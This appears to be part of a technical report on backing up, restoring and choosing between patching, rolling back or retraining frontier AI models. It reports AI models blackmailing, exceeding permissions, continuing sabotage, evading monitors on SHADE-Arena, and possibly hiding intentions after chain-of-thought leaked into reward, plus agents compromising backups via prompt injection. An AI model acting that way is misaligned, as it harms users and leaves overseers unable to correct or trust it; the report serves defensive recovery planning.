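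Logs also miss any copy the developer has forgotten. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists extra copies without proper monitoring among the ways weights can be stolen. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions weights left on researchers' laptops. Before adding a backup, a developer should find and delete these stray copies, because they increase the risk of theft and are no use in a planned recovery.

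### RAND's security levels

How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the report covers 38 distinct methods of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Security Level 1 (SL1) protects against amateurs, SL3 against organised cybercriminals or insiders, and SL5 against states that have made the model a priority target.

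The security levels apply to the backup store as well as to the machines that run the model, since a thief will choose whichever is easier to steal from. If a developer protects its serving machines to SL3 but its archive to SL1, its weights are protected only to SL1.

SL5 would change how developers make backups. Thiergart and colleagues put every system with direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing data makes it impractical to steal the weights over the network, even if other defences fail. It also slows backups. At an illustrative 1 megabyte per second, sending 2 TB of weights out of the enclave would take 23 days, and a 14 TB training state would take more than five months. Developers would therefore have to move large backups on encrypted drives, and they would need another enclave at any second site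 where they load the model.

The draft SL5 standard gives little direct help with recovery. Availability is one of its goals, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and includes none of NIST's contingency-planning controls, which deal with backups. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on existing government baselines for high-security systems. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026, and the task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

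RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the framework beyond weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It identifies 44 methods of attack and proposes five more security levels for these insights. According to the report, developers can gather weights in one place and secure them, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

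A full backup brings together much of what a developer needs to retrain a model, including training code, reward functions and data records. These materials could also help a competitor build a similar model. Developers can limit the damage from a single theft by encrypting them and the weights with different keys, although a retraining team will then need access to both.

### Official guidance on recovery

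NIST's preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its section on recovery describes three degrees of difficulty. In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data from a backup, updates software or changes credentials. In harder cases it rolls back to an older version, and in the hardest it may have to retrain the model completely.

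Megas and colleagues call for organisations to verify backups before using them and to test old models regularly for "concept drift" and other degradation. Drift comes from changes in the world rather than in the stored file, so these tests show whether an old model still suits its present use. The draft also recommends testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning, then confirming that the restored system has normal accuracy and no leftover poisoning before declaring the recovery complete.

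The draft gives that last advice only for AI used in cyber defence. For the security of AI systems in general, its entry on checking restored systems says only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. That isn't enough if standard practice means comparing hashes, because a model poisoned before it was backed up would still match its recorded hash. Every developer would do well to follow the stricter advice.

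The draft is unfinished. NIST has renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, and its web page now refers to "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. According to the page, NIST is reviewing comments, and the only version listed is the preliminary draft from December 2025. In NIST's April slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the roadmap lists an initial public draft and a final version as still to come. NIST also plans separate sets of security controls for AI developers and for AI agents.

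Europe already has a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. According to slides by Cadzow, the standard's forerunner drew on a public consultation about a UK code of practice. techUK, a trade association, reports that the British government wants more companies to adopt the standard.

The standard requires ("shall") developers and the organisations that operate AI systems to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. It also requires operators to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. But it only recommends ("should") that operators ensure they can restore a "known good state", a term that ETSI doesn't define. An organisation could therefore meet the requirements with a well-tested plan and still have no clean copy to restore.

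ETSI is firmer about the records that help identify a clean copy. Developers must publish hashes for any model components they share, and must document where public training data came from, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that a separate ETSI specification requires the computing platforms AI runs on to support backup and recovery of stored data and system configuration. These platforms must also not allow remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine.

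### Keeping the backup store separate from AI agents

AI agents need credentials to do their work, and they may end up with more access than anyone intended, as happened when an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. If the cluster where agents run shares an administrator account with the backup store, an agent that obtains that account can change or delete the copies its developer would need to replace it.

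An AI agent might compromise backups without planning to, for example by deleting old checkpoints when told to free up disk space or by following malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that deliberately sabotage research or copy themselves out of the developer's control, which they treat as a kind of insider threat. The first version of their standard has no measures specifically for such models, but it keeps experiments run by AI outside the weight enclaves.

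NIST's slides suggest giving AI systems their own identities and credentials so that organisations can trace what each one does. ETSI requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Both measures reduce the risk, but neither is enough if the same administrators control both the agents' cluster and the backups, because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can rewrite the permissions.

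Backups are safer when the backup system fetches checkpoints itself, using an account that can only read from the cluster, and the cluster has no account on the backup system. The backup system has its own login service, and its administrators don't run the training cluster. They shouldn't use AI agents for this work, because a coding assistant on an administrator's laptop can often use whatever logins are open there, which would reconnect the two systems without anyone deciding to.

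This separation protects only copies the backup system has already fetched. If an agent alters the weights on the cluster before the next transfer, the developer has to restore an older, locked copy.

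## Testing that a saved model can be restored

Until developers restore a backup, they know only that a program reported saving it. The file may be incomplete, the decryption key may be missing, or the model may need software that nobody kept. These problems usually stay hidden until someone tries to use the copy, which, without testing, happens in an emergency.

In 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database and found that its backups had failed. GitLab (2017) reported that none of its five methods for copying data was working reliably or had been set up properly. One storage area meant for backups was empty. A backup program had used the wrong version of the database software and failed without raising an alarm. The company had to restore a copy that was six hours old. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January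 31* (2017), the site was unavailable for many hours, and changes to about 5,000 projects were permanently lost. GitLab now includes test restores in its backup policy. Backups of AI models can fail for the same reasons.

### Recovery objectives

Before testing a restore, a developer has to decide how long it may take and how much work may be lost. The usual terms for these limits come from NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010). The recovery point objective, introduced earlier, limits the work lost, and the recovery time objective limits how long a system can be unavailable. NIST says the recovery time objective should normally be shorter than the longest outage the organisation can tolerate, because staff may still have data to process once the system is running.

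Checking the restored system also takes time. *DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, calls this "work recovery time" and counts it separately. For an AI model, the checks can take longer than copying and loading the files, so a developer who measures the outage only up to the model's first answer will underestimate its length. The proposed targets below include time for the checks.

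| Situation | Most work lost | Longest time until sound | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model, with the previous release on standby | None | 15 minutes | Chips reserved for the previous release |
| Deployed model, restored from the archive | None | 4 hours | Weights, serving software and tests that are ready to run |
| Training run after an ordinary crash | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | A recent checkpoint inside the cluster |
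| Training run after losing all the cluster's storage | 1 day | 24 hours | A daily copy on a separate system |

A deployed model can have a recovery point objective of zero because its weights don't change after release. Users' conversations and an agent's memory keep changing, so they need separate backups and a separate objective.

Faster recovery costs more. Storing 2 TB of weights costs about $40 a month at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier. Keeping one copy loaded on 16 chips costs about $46,000 a month, assuming $4 per chip per hour. That copy could serve only a small part of a popular model's traffic. A developer might therefore keep the previous release on standby for a few weeks after each update and rely on the archive for older releases.

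### A restore drill from start to finish

In a restore drill, staff restore a real backup as if they had lost the working system. Discussing the plan is easier and safer, but it can't reveal that the backup storage is empty. Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2016), in *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, acknowledge that organisations may want to avoid real tests because these can disrupt operations. They still recommend a mix of tests and discussions, since it is better to discover a problem while there is time to fix it.

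NIST accepts a discussion as a test of the recovery plan for systems whose loss would do little harm. For the most important systems, which would include a model that millions of people use, it calls for a full-scale exercise that includes switching to another site and restoring the system to a known state. CMS's *Information System Contingency Plan (ISCP) Exercise Handbook* requires an exercise every year and a technical test at least every other year. The software used to serve AI models changes quickly, so a drill every three months would be more suitable.

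The drill begins with a written time limit and criteria for passing. Someone outside the restore team then picks a backup at random from the whole archive, including old releases and saved training states. If the team chose, it might pick a recent copy it already knew how to load.

Next, the team rebuilds the model's environment on clean machines with no access to the working system. Otherwise the restored model might load its tokenizer from a shared drive that would be unavailable in a real disaster. The team follows the written instructions without help from the people who wrote them. CMS records a deficiency if any participant arrives without their own copy of the plan. The person running the drill can also introduce surprises, such as a key holder who can't be reached or a corrupt first copy.

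The team requests access to the backup, copies it, and checks its signature and hashes before opening it. The team then starts the software, loads the weights, and compares the restored model with its saved records. An observer notes when each step starts and ends. The times below are illustrative, for a one-trillion-weight model stored at another site and copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

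| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Get approval to read the backup | 30 minutes |
| Copy 2 TB of weights | 27 minutes |
| Check the signature and hashes, using eight servers | 2 minutes |
| Start the software and load the weights | 15 minutes |
| Compare outputs on fixed inputs | 10 minutes |
| Run capability and safety evaluations | 120 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours 24 minutes |

This drill would meet the four-hour target with 36 minutes to spare. A faster connection would save less than half an hour, while running the evaluations on twice as many machines could save an hour.

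For a training state, the team also needs to show that training can continue. It can load a checkpoint from the middle of a run, train for 100 steps on the data that originally came next, and compare the loss at each step with the original log. A jump in the loss may mean the optimizer's averages are missing. If the losses are close on average but don't match from step to step, the program may have lost its place in the data.

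After the test, the team records the backup it used, how long each step took, the results and any departures from the instructions. It assigns someone to fix each problem and deletes the restored copy. Bartock and colleagues suggest tracking the percentage of restorations that succeed on time. They also encourage organisations to share what they learn from real recoveries.

No major AI laboratory appears to have published results from a drill in which it restored a released model from its archive. The closest published evidence is about recovery from crashes during training, such as Meta's measurements of restart times on about 100,000 GPUs. These measurements show that a program can reload a recent checkpoint on the system that wrote it, which is much easier than restoring a two-year-old model on a new system.

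### Four acceptance tests

A restored model should pass four tests, ordered from least to most demanding, before it returns to full service. If it fails any of them, the restore stops until someone explains the failure.

| Test | What passing shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes are identical | The files are the ones the developer saved | Missing software, or a fault that was already in the model |
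| Outputs on fixed inputs match within a tolerance | The weights, tokenizer and software work together as before | Changes on other inputs or in long answers |
| Scores on capability and safety evaluations match | The model performs about as well as before on the subjects tested | Rare failures and untested behaviour |
| Behaviour is normal on a small share of live traffic | The whole service works with real users and tools | Failures that are too rare to appear or that nobody recognises |

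Checking the hashes before the outputs also helps with diagnosis. If the hashes match but the outputs don't, the weights are intact and the problem is probably in the software, settings or hardware.

For the second test, the developer can give the restored model the original answer one token at a time, record the probability it assigns to each token, and compare these probabilities with the saved ones. This is better than comparing the text of two answers, because one different word early on can change everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses token probabilities to study how outputs vary across several types of chip and batch sizes from 2 to 16.

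Before archiving a model, the developer can set the tolerance by running the same inputs through it on different machines and measuring how much the probabilities vary. The developer should also run the test on a model that ought to fail, such as the previous release. If that model passes, the tolerance is too loose.

The third test should compare individual answers as well as total scores. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examines how total scores can hide changes in diffusion language models. Suppose that after a model is restored, 100 of its 1,000 answers switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the changes were random, about 50 would be improvements and 50 would be mistakes, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of 10. A split of 35 improvements and 65 mistakes lowers the score by only 3 percentage points, but the difference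 of 30 is three standard deviations from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A model that was unsafe when the developer saved it can match all its old results and pass the first three tests. Safety evaluations should therefore require a minimum score as well as a comparison with the old results. If another company's model graded the original answers and is no longer available, the developer can have a new grader score both the saved answers and the restored model's answers.

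The fourth test exposes real people to a model that may be faulty. Developers can avoid this in a drill by sending the restored model copies of live requests and hiding its answers, if their privacy rules allow it. A restored agent must run in this drill without working tools, because it could otherwise repeat an email or payment that the live system has already sent.

### Why a correct restore can give different outputs

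Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result after each calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0.1, but a computer gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to such a large number. If the computer subtracts the two large numbers first, it gives 0.1.

A language model adds up millions of numbers for each token. Servers process requests in groups called batches, and a program may add the numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The same question can therefore produce slightly different results at busy and quiet times. These differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another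 run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when it was prompted 1,000 times with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The temperature was set to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so if a developer had saved it as the reference, an exact comparison would have rejected the same model 922 times out of 1,000.

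Thinking Machines found that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work is a common explanation, but it doesn't usually affect the answers, because the same calculation on the same batch gives the same result every time. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer changed the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the better of two modified versions.

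A developer could use the slower software for the second acceptance test and the faster software to serve users. The third test should then run on the faster software, because that is what users will get. Even the modified calculations may not give identical results on different chips or with a new software version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists chip models, drivers and library updates among the causes of numerical differences.

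Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three questions. On MATH500, a larger set, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

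A drop of several points on a short test is weak evidence of a bad restore. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model several times with some randomness and reporting the average, or using 32-bit calculations for a single run. Developers should save results in the same form, because a single old score doesn't show how much it would have varied across runs.

### How many clean samples are enough

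A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

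| Samples with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes a test of 3,000 samples without a failure could still fail 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test is too small to show that. A single failure in the test would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing the same test, and would then fail about 100 times a day.

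Live traffic provides more samples. One per cent of a million daily conversations is 10,000, so a day without failures would put the limit at 0.03%, or 300 failures a day at full traffic. That holds only if a person or program checks all 10,000 conversations. If the checker catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble real use. Asking ten questions 300 times each doesn't provide 3,000 independent samples. Random sampling is unlikely to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger, so testers have to search for backdoors deliberately.

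After four successful drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 53% (using the full formula, because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for very small samples). Developers can't run thousands of full drills, so they should automate the simpler checks. A program can verify the hashes of every archived copy each month and load a few randomly chosen models each week, leaving the quarterly drills to test the staff and the instructions.

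### When the original software or hardware is gone

Models become harder to restore as they age, even if their files remain intact. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, which could mean keeping them through many generations of chips. If a container is stored with every library it needs, nobody has to download them from a website that may have closed, but the stored software may not support new chips.

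One solution is to keep some old machines. They give the closest match to the original outputs, but parts fail and replacements become hard to find. NIST warns that stored equipment costs money up front and can become obsolete or unsuitable. For a large model, the developer would also need to keep enough chips to hold all the weights, plus the network equipment that connects the chips.

Moving the model to new software is usually more practical. To make this possible, the archive should include a short, plain program that defines every calculation in the model without relying on features of a particular chip. The program can be too slow to serve users, because engineers only need it to check a faster version. Saving the tokenizer's rules and a description of every array in plain text also helps.

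New chips may not support the number format an old model used. Converting 16-bit weights to 32 bits solves this without changing their values, because the larger format can represent every 16-bit number exactly. The conversion doubles the memory needed, from 2 TB to 4 TB for a one-trillion-weight model. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, is a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. The outputs may still differ slightly from the original ones, because the original calculations used lower precision.

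Converted files have new hashes, so they can't pass the first acceptance test against the original record. The developer should keep the original files, sign the converted ones separately, and record the program that made them. The other tests can then show whether the converted model behaves like the original. Engineers should ideally convert a model while the old version still runs, so they can give both versions new inputs and investigate any differences. Once the old version stops working, they can compare the converted model only with saved outputs.

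## Choosing between a patch, a rollback and retraining

A developer who discovers a fault in a model can patch the model, roll back to an earlier release, or retrain. A patch corrects the current version, either by training the weights further or by changing something around them, such as a filter or the system prompt. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and disclose the fault. The choice depends largely on when the fault began, because that determines which backups are free of it.

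### A decision procedure

The procedure below is a proposal. It starts with the urgent steps so that the developer can limit the harm before understanding the cause.

1. Contain the fault. Remove the model's access to tools, switch off the affected feature, or take the model out of service. If an earlier release lacks the fault, a temporary rollback can keep the service running during the investigation.
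2. Preserve the evidence. Pause the automatic deletion of checkpoints and logs, and save the faulty version along with the requests that revealed the fault.
3. Date the fault. Find out when its cause entered the training or the software.
4. List the copies that predate the fault. For each copy, note whether it has passed a restore test and which later fixes it lacks.
5. Compare the costs and risks of a patch, a rollback, retraining, and keeping the model as it is.
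6. Decide. A named person with the authority to do so makes the choice.
7. Record the decision, the evidence for it, the options rejected, and any finding that would reopen the question.

Pausing deletion is urgent because the best restore point may be about to expire. Under the schedule proposed earlier, the developer deletes daily copies after two weeks. If a fault goes unnoticed for 12 days, only the two oldest daily copies predate it, and the clean-up program would delete both within about two days. The developer would then have to use a weekly copy and might repeat several more days of training.

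### What favours each choice

| Choice | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The cause is outside the weights, or the fault is narrow and well understood | The fault disappears from the tests but not from the model |
| Roll back | The fault is causing harm now, and an earlier release lacks it | The old version lacks later security and safety fixes |
| Retrain | The fault is serious and in the weights, and a clean checkpoint exists | High cost, long delay and possible new faults |
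| Keep the model and disclose the fault | The fault does little harm, and no important safeguard depends on what it damaged | The developer underestimates the damage, or later models inherit it |

Patches work best when the developer knows the cause. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes a simple case in which Claude refused too many requests about AI safety research. Engineers showed that certain stylistic features of prompts triggered the refusals, and traced the problem to an imbalance between two kinds of training data. They corrected the imbalance without training the model on any safety research.

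Another fault, a tendency of Claude agents to resort to blackmail, took several months to correct. Anthropic believes the model learned this behaviour during base training and that later training did not suppress it enough. Every post-training checkpoint would have such a fault, so retraining would mean repeating the base stage with different data, which left a patch as the only cheap option.

If engineers adjust a patch until the model passes the test that revealed the fault, the model may also behave well on that test and badly elsewhere. Anthropic therefore keeps three sets of material separate. Engineers try out fixes on a simple test that recreates the fault, take the training data for the fix from a different source, and never adjust the fix against the monitoring that found the fault. For example, after staff saw Mythos Preview take destructive shortcuts and exceed its permissions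 in early internal use, the company added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. The tasks did not copy the settings where the behaviour had occurred, so any improvement in those settings would have to come from a more general change in the model.

A rollback is usually the fastest way to stop harm, but it removes whatever improved since the old release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model takes far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and is more honest about flawed code. But the model is also somewhat easier to manipulate through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Rolling back to Opus 4.7 would reduce that weakness but bring back more reckless actions. Anthropic found that its additional safeguards closed the gap in prompt injection resistance in practice, so a patch outside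 the weights is the better choice here.

The age of a copy doesn't show how safe it is. One test of Mythos Preview gave the model a task in which someone had already taken small steps to sabotage research, and measured how often it continued the sabotage. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, an earlier checkpoint did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the older Opus 4.6. On this measure, rolling back from the later Mythos checkpoint to the earlier one would increase the rate of sabotage, but rolling back to Opus 4.6 would reduce it. The developer therefore needs test results for every copy it might restore.

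Security fixes in the surrounding software are easier to keep, because a developer can often run old weights with current serving software and safety classifiers, provided it tests the combination first.

Retraining makes sense when a fault is too serious to leave in place and too deep to patch. Its cost depends on how much of the training the developer has to repeat. Ettinger and colleagues assumed a price of about $49,000 a day for Olmo 3. At that price, repeating the nine days of post-training would cost about $440,000, compared with $2.75 million for the whole run. Restarting one stage too early can therefore cost about six times as much as necessary, while restarting one stage too late can leave the fault in the retrained model.

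### Dating the fault

Dating a fault is the hardest part of the procedure because the behaviour developers notice may appear long after its cause. If they don't know the cause, they can test old checkpoints to see which ones show the behaviour.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 checkpoints from one training run. The model was sound when the run began, and the last checkpoint is faulty. Testing every checkpoint would be slow, but a binary search can find the first faulty one in at most ten tests. The developer tests the middle checkpoint. If it is faulty, the fault began there or earlier; otherwise, it began later. The developer then repeats the test on the remaining half. Each test halves the number of possible starting points, so ten tests are enough for up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, checkpoints.

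If the fault began at checkpoint 400, the search would go as follows.

| Test | Checkpoint | Correct result | Where the fault could have begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Faulty | 1–500 |
| 2 | 250 | Clean | 251–500 |
| 3 | 375 | Clean | 376–500 |
| 4 | 437 | Faulty | 376–437 |
| 5 | 406 | Faulty | 376–406 |
| 6 | 390 | Clean | 391–406 |
| 7 | 398 | Clean | 399–406 |
| 8 | 402 | Faulty | 399–402 |
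| 9 | 400 | Faulty | 399–400 |
| 10 | 399 | Clean | 400 |

The developer would restore checkpoint 399. This works only if the fault persists once it has appeared and the test always detects it.

Real tests miss some faults. Suppose the test wrongly passes 10% of faulty checkpoints but never fails a clean one. In the example, five of the ten tests are run on faulty checkpoints, and the search gives the right answer only if the test catches all five. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the fault had begun at the first checkpoint, nine tests would be run on faulty checkpoints and the chance would drop to 39%.

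Each of these errors leads the developer to a faulty restore point. If the test misses the fault at checkpoint 500, the developer concludes that the fault began later and doesn't test the earlier checkpoints again. Even if all the remaining tests are correct, the developer will identify checkpoint 500 as the last clean one, although the fault began 100 checkpoints earlier. The remaining tests will all find the fault, as they would if checkpoint 500 were clean, so their results won't reveal the mistake.

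A false alarm does less damage than a missed fault. If the test wrongly flags a clean checkpoint, the developer goes back further than necessary and repeats some good training, but the restore point is still clean. Developers should therefore treat a doubtful result as a sign of the fault.

Repeating tests helps if the misses are independent. Testing every apparently clean checkpoint a second time would cut the miss rate to 1% and raise the chance of a correct search to 95%, but would take five more tests in this example. Testing only the final choice three more times would expose a faulty restore point 99.9% of the time, although the developer would then have to search again. The extra tests are worth running because without them, a 41% chance of choosing a faulty checkpoint with $440,000 at stake means an average loss of about $180,000.

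Repeating a test doesn't help if it never includes the kind of request that triggers the fault. A rare fault also needs a large sample, as in the acceptance tests. If a fault shows up in one response in 1,000, each test needs about 2,300 responses to keep the chance of missing it at 10%.

Some faults have no clear starting point. An unwanted behavior may grow from one response in 100,000 to one in 100 over several weeks, so its apparent start date depends on how sensitive the test is. Other faults disappear for a while and return, so a clean result at checkpoint 500 doesn't prove that checkpoint 300 is clean. In either case, the developer can test checkpoints at regular intervals across the whole run, or choose a restore point well before the first sign of trouble.

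Training records can date the cause of a failure more reliably than the model's behaviour can. If the cause is a bad data file or a programming error, the data manifest or the history of code changes may show exactly when it entered the run. The developer can then restore the last checkpoint before that moment, even if the model didn't misbehave until much later.

### Approving a restore point

Even a copy that seems to predate the fault may be unsuitable. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) distinguish the newest saved state from the newest state that current evidence supports. They studied agents that fail partway through a task, so their saved states hold documents and progress rather than model weights. A developer choosing a checkpoint faces a similar decision, though.

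In Zhang and Liu's main example, an agent editing a document saves version A, which passes its checks, and then version B, which fails one. Soon afterwards, a tool stops working. Their system continues from A if A's approval is still valid and the next action is safe to repeat, whereas a program that always restores the newest copy would continue from B. If the agent may already have changed something in an outside system, the rules can require it to stop for review, even though A is sound. The system must therefore either approve a specific action from a specific copy or refuse to continue.

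Zhang and Liu compared this approach with the simpler method of restoring the newest copy. In 12 scripted scenarios, the newest copy was also the approved one, so both methods restored it. In four others, the rules excluded the newest copy. The simpler method still restored it, but the final document was valid each time because a later step repaired the damage. In a test with 20 pairs of documents written by a language model, the simpler method restored the rejected file from every pair, and all of these files passed the final check after repairs.

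Agents that restored any good copy repeated less work than those that started again. When a task failed at its eighth step, an agent that started again needed 16 step attempts in total, while one that restored the copy saved after the seventh step needed nine. The two restoring methods did equally well here because they had the same copy to restore.

A separate test ran 18 cases twice each to check whether the system could refuse to let the agent continue. The rules required the agent to continue in 12 of the 36 runs and to stop in the other 24, because the evidence had expired or an outside action was unresolved. The system made the right decision in all 36. This shows only that the software followed its rules, because Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and built the cases around them. They did not measure how often real agents restore the wrong state.

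In another test, a modified program allowed itself an extra action and reported the altered rules as the intended ones. The checker accepted the run because the records agreed with one another. When the checker had its own copy of the rules from before the run, it detected the change, but only after the action had been taken.

The results suggest that good scores after retraining can't prove that a model started from a clean checkpoint. Later training might hide a fault in the starting weights, much as the repairs hid the rejected files. Before retraining, a developer should write down why it considers the checkpoint clean, and someone outside the restore team should set and keep the criteria.

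### When reasoning text reaches the reward signal

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this choice in 2026, after discovering the same fault in their training. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The CoT can reveal that a model intends to cheat or deceive. Developers try to keep it out of the reward signal in reinforcement learning, because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave its intentions out of the CoT and still act on them.

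In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

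Anthropic says it found errors in its training process while developing Mythos Preview, but its account of this error includes no discovery date and no mention of retraining. It released the model to a limited group of customers and disclosed the error. The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in part in Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, reports the same error in 7.8% of episodes.

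Public statements give only a rough idea of when the error began. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. That suggests the error came later, but it may already have been present without Anthropic knowing. Saved copies of what the reward code received during Opus 4.5's training would be much better evidence.

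None of the usual remedies was attractive. Rolling back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 would have restored a model trained with the same error. Correcting the reward code protects future training but doesn't change existing weights. Retraining would require a checkpoint from before the first affected episode, and if the affected tasks were in use from the start of reinforcement learning, that would mean repeating the whole stage.

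It is also unclear how much damage there was to undo, because Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the exposure significantly affected the model's reasoning. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The exposure may have contributed, but so may the model's greater general ability. In another test, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not make the model worse at mathematics. This suggests that the model doesn't hide information in its choice of words, but its written reasoning could still leave out something relevant.

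Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, was more concerned about Anthropic's procedures than about this model. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood points out that a different error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples. Claude Opus 4 had the problem too, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid it. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first technical error, and that similar failures could be disastrous with more powerful models.

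The smaller error would have been easier to undo. It occurred mostly near the end of training, so a checkpoint from shortly before it would have preserved most of the work. But it was harder to find. Redwood Research suggests having someone inspect 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. Such a sample has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode if 8% of episodes are affected, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% are.

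Redwood also proposes changing only the chain of thought in a saved episode and checking whether the reward changes. A developer could find when the error was introduced by running this test on old versions of the reward code, without loading any model. Redwood estimates that a reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

Redwood concedes that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview relied little on being able to read the model's reasoning, and for that reason does not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. This limited reliance also helps to justify keeping the model in use, because the error weakened evidence that Anthropic had mostly not counted on. The same error would be a stronger reason to retrain a model if its developer relied on its reasoning to detect sabotage.

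OpenAI relies more on monitoring its models' chain of thought, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an important part of the company's safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when reasoning text reaches the reward signal, and used it to scan past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that in some of these runs, graders (language models that score responses) had been able to read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of training attempts.

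OpenAI then looked for signs of damage. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't. A measure of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure. A rerun that fixes only the fault is the most direct test of the fault's effect, because it produces the model the developer would have had without it. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

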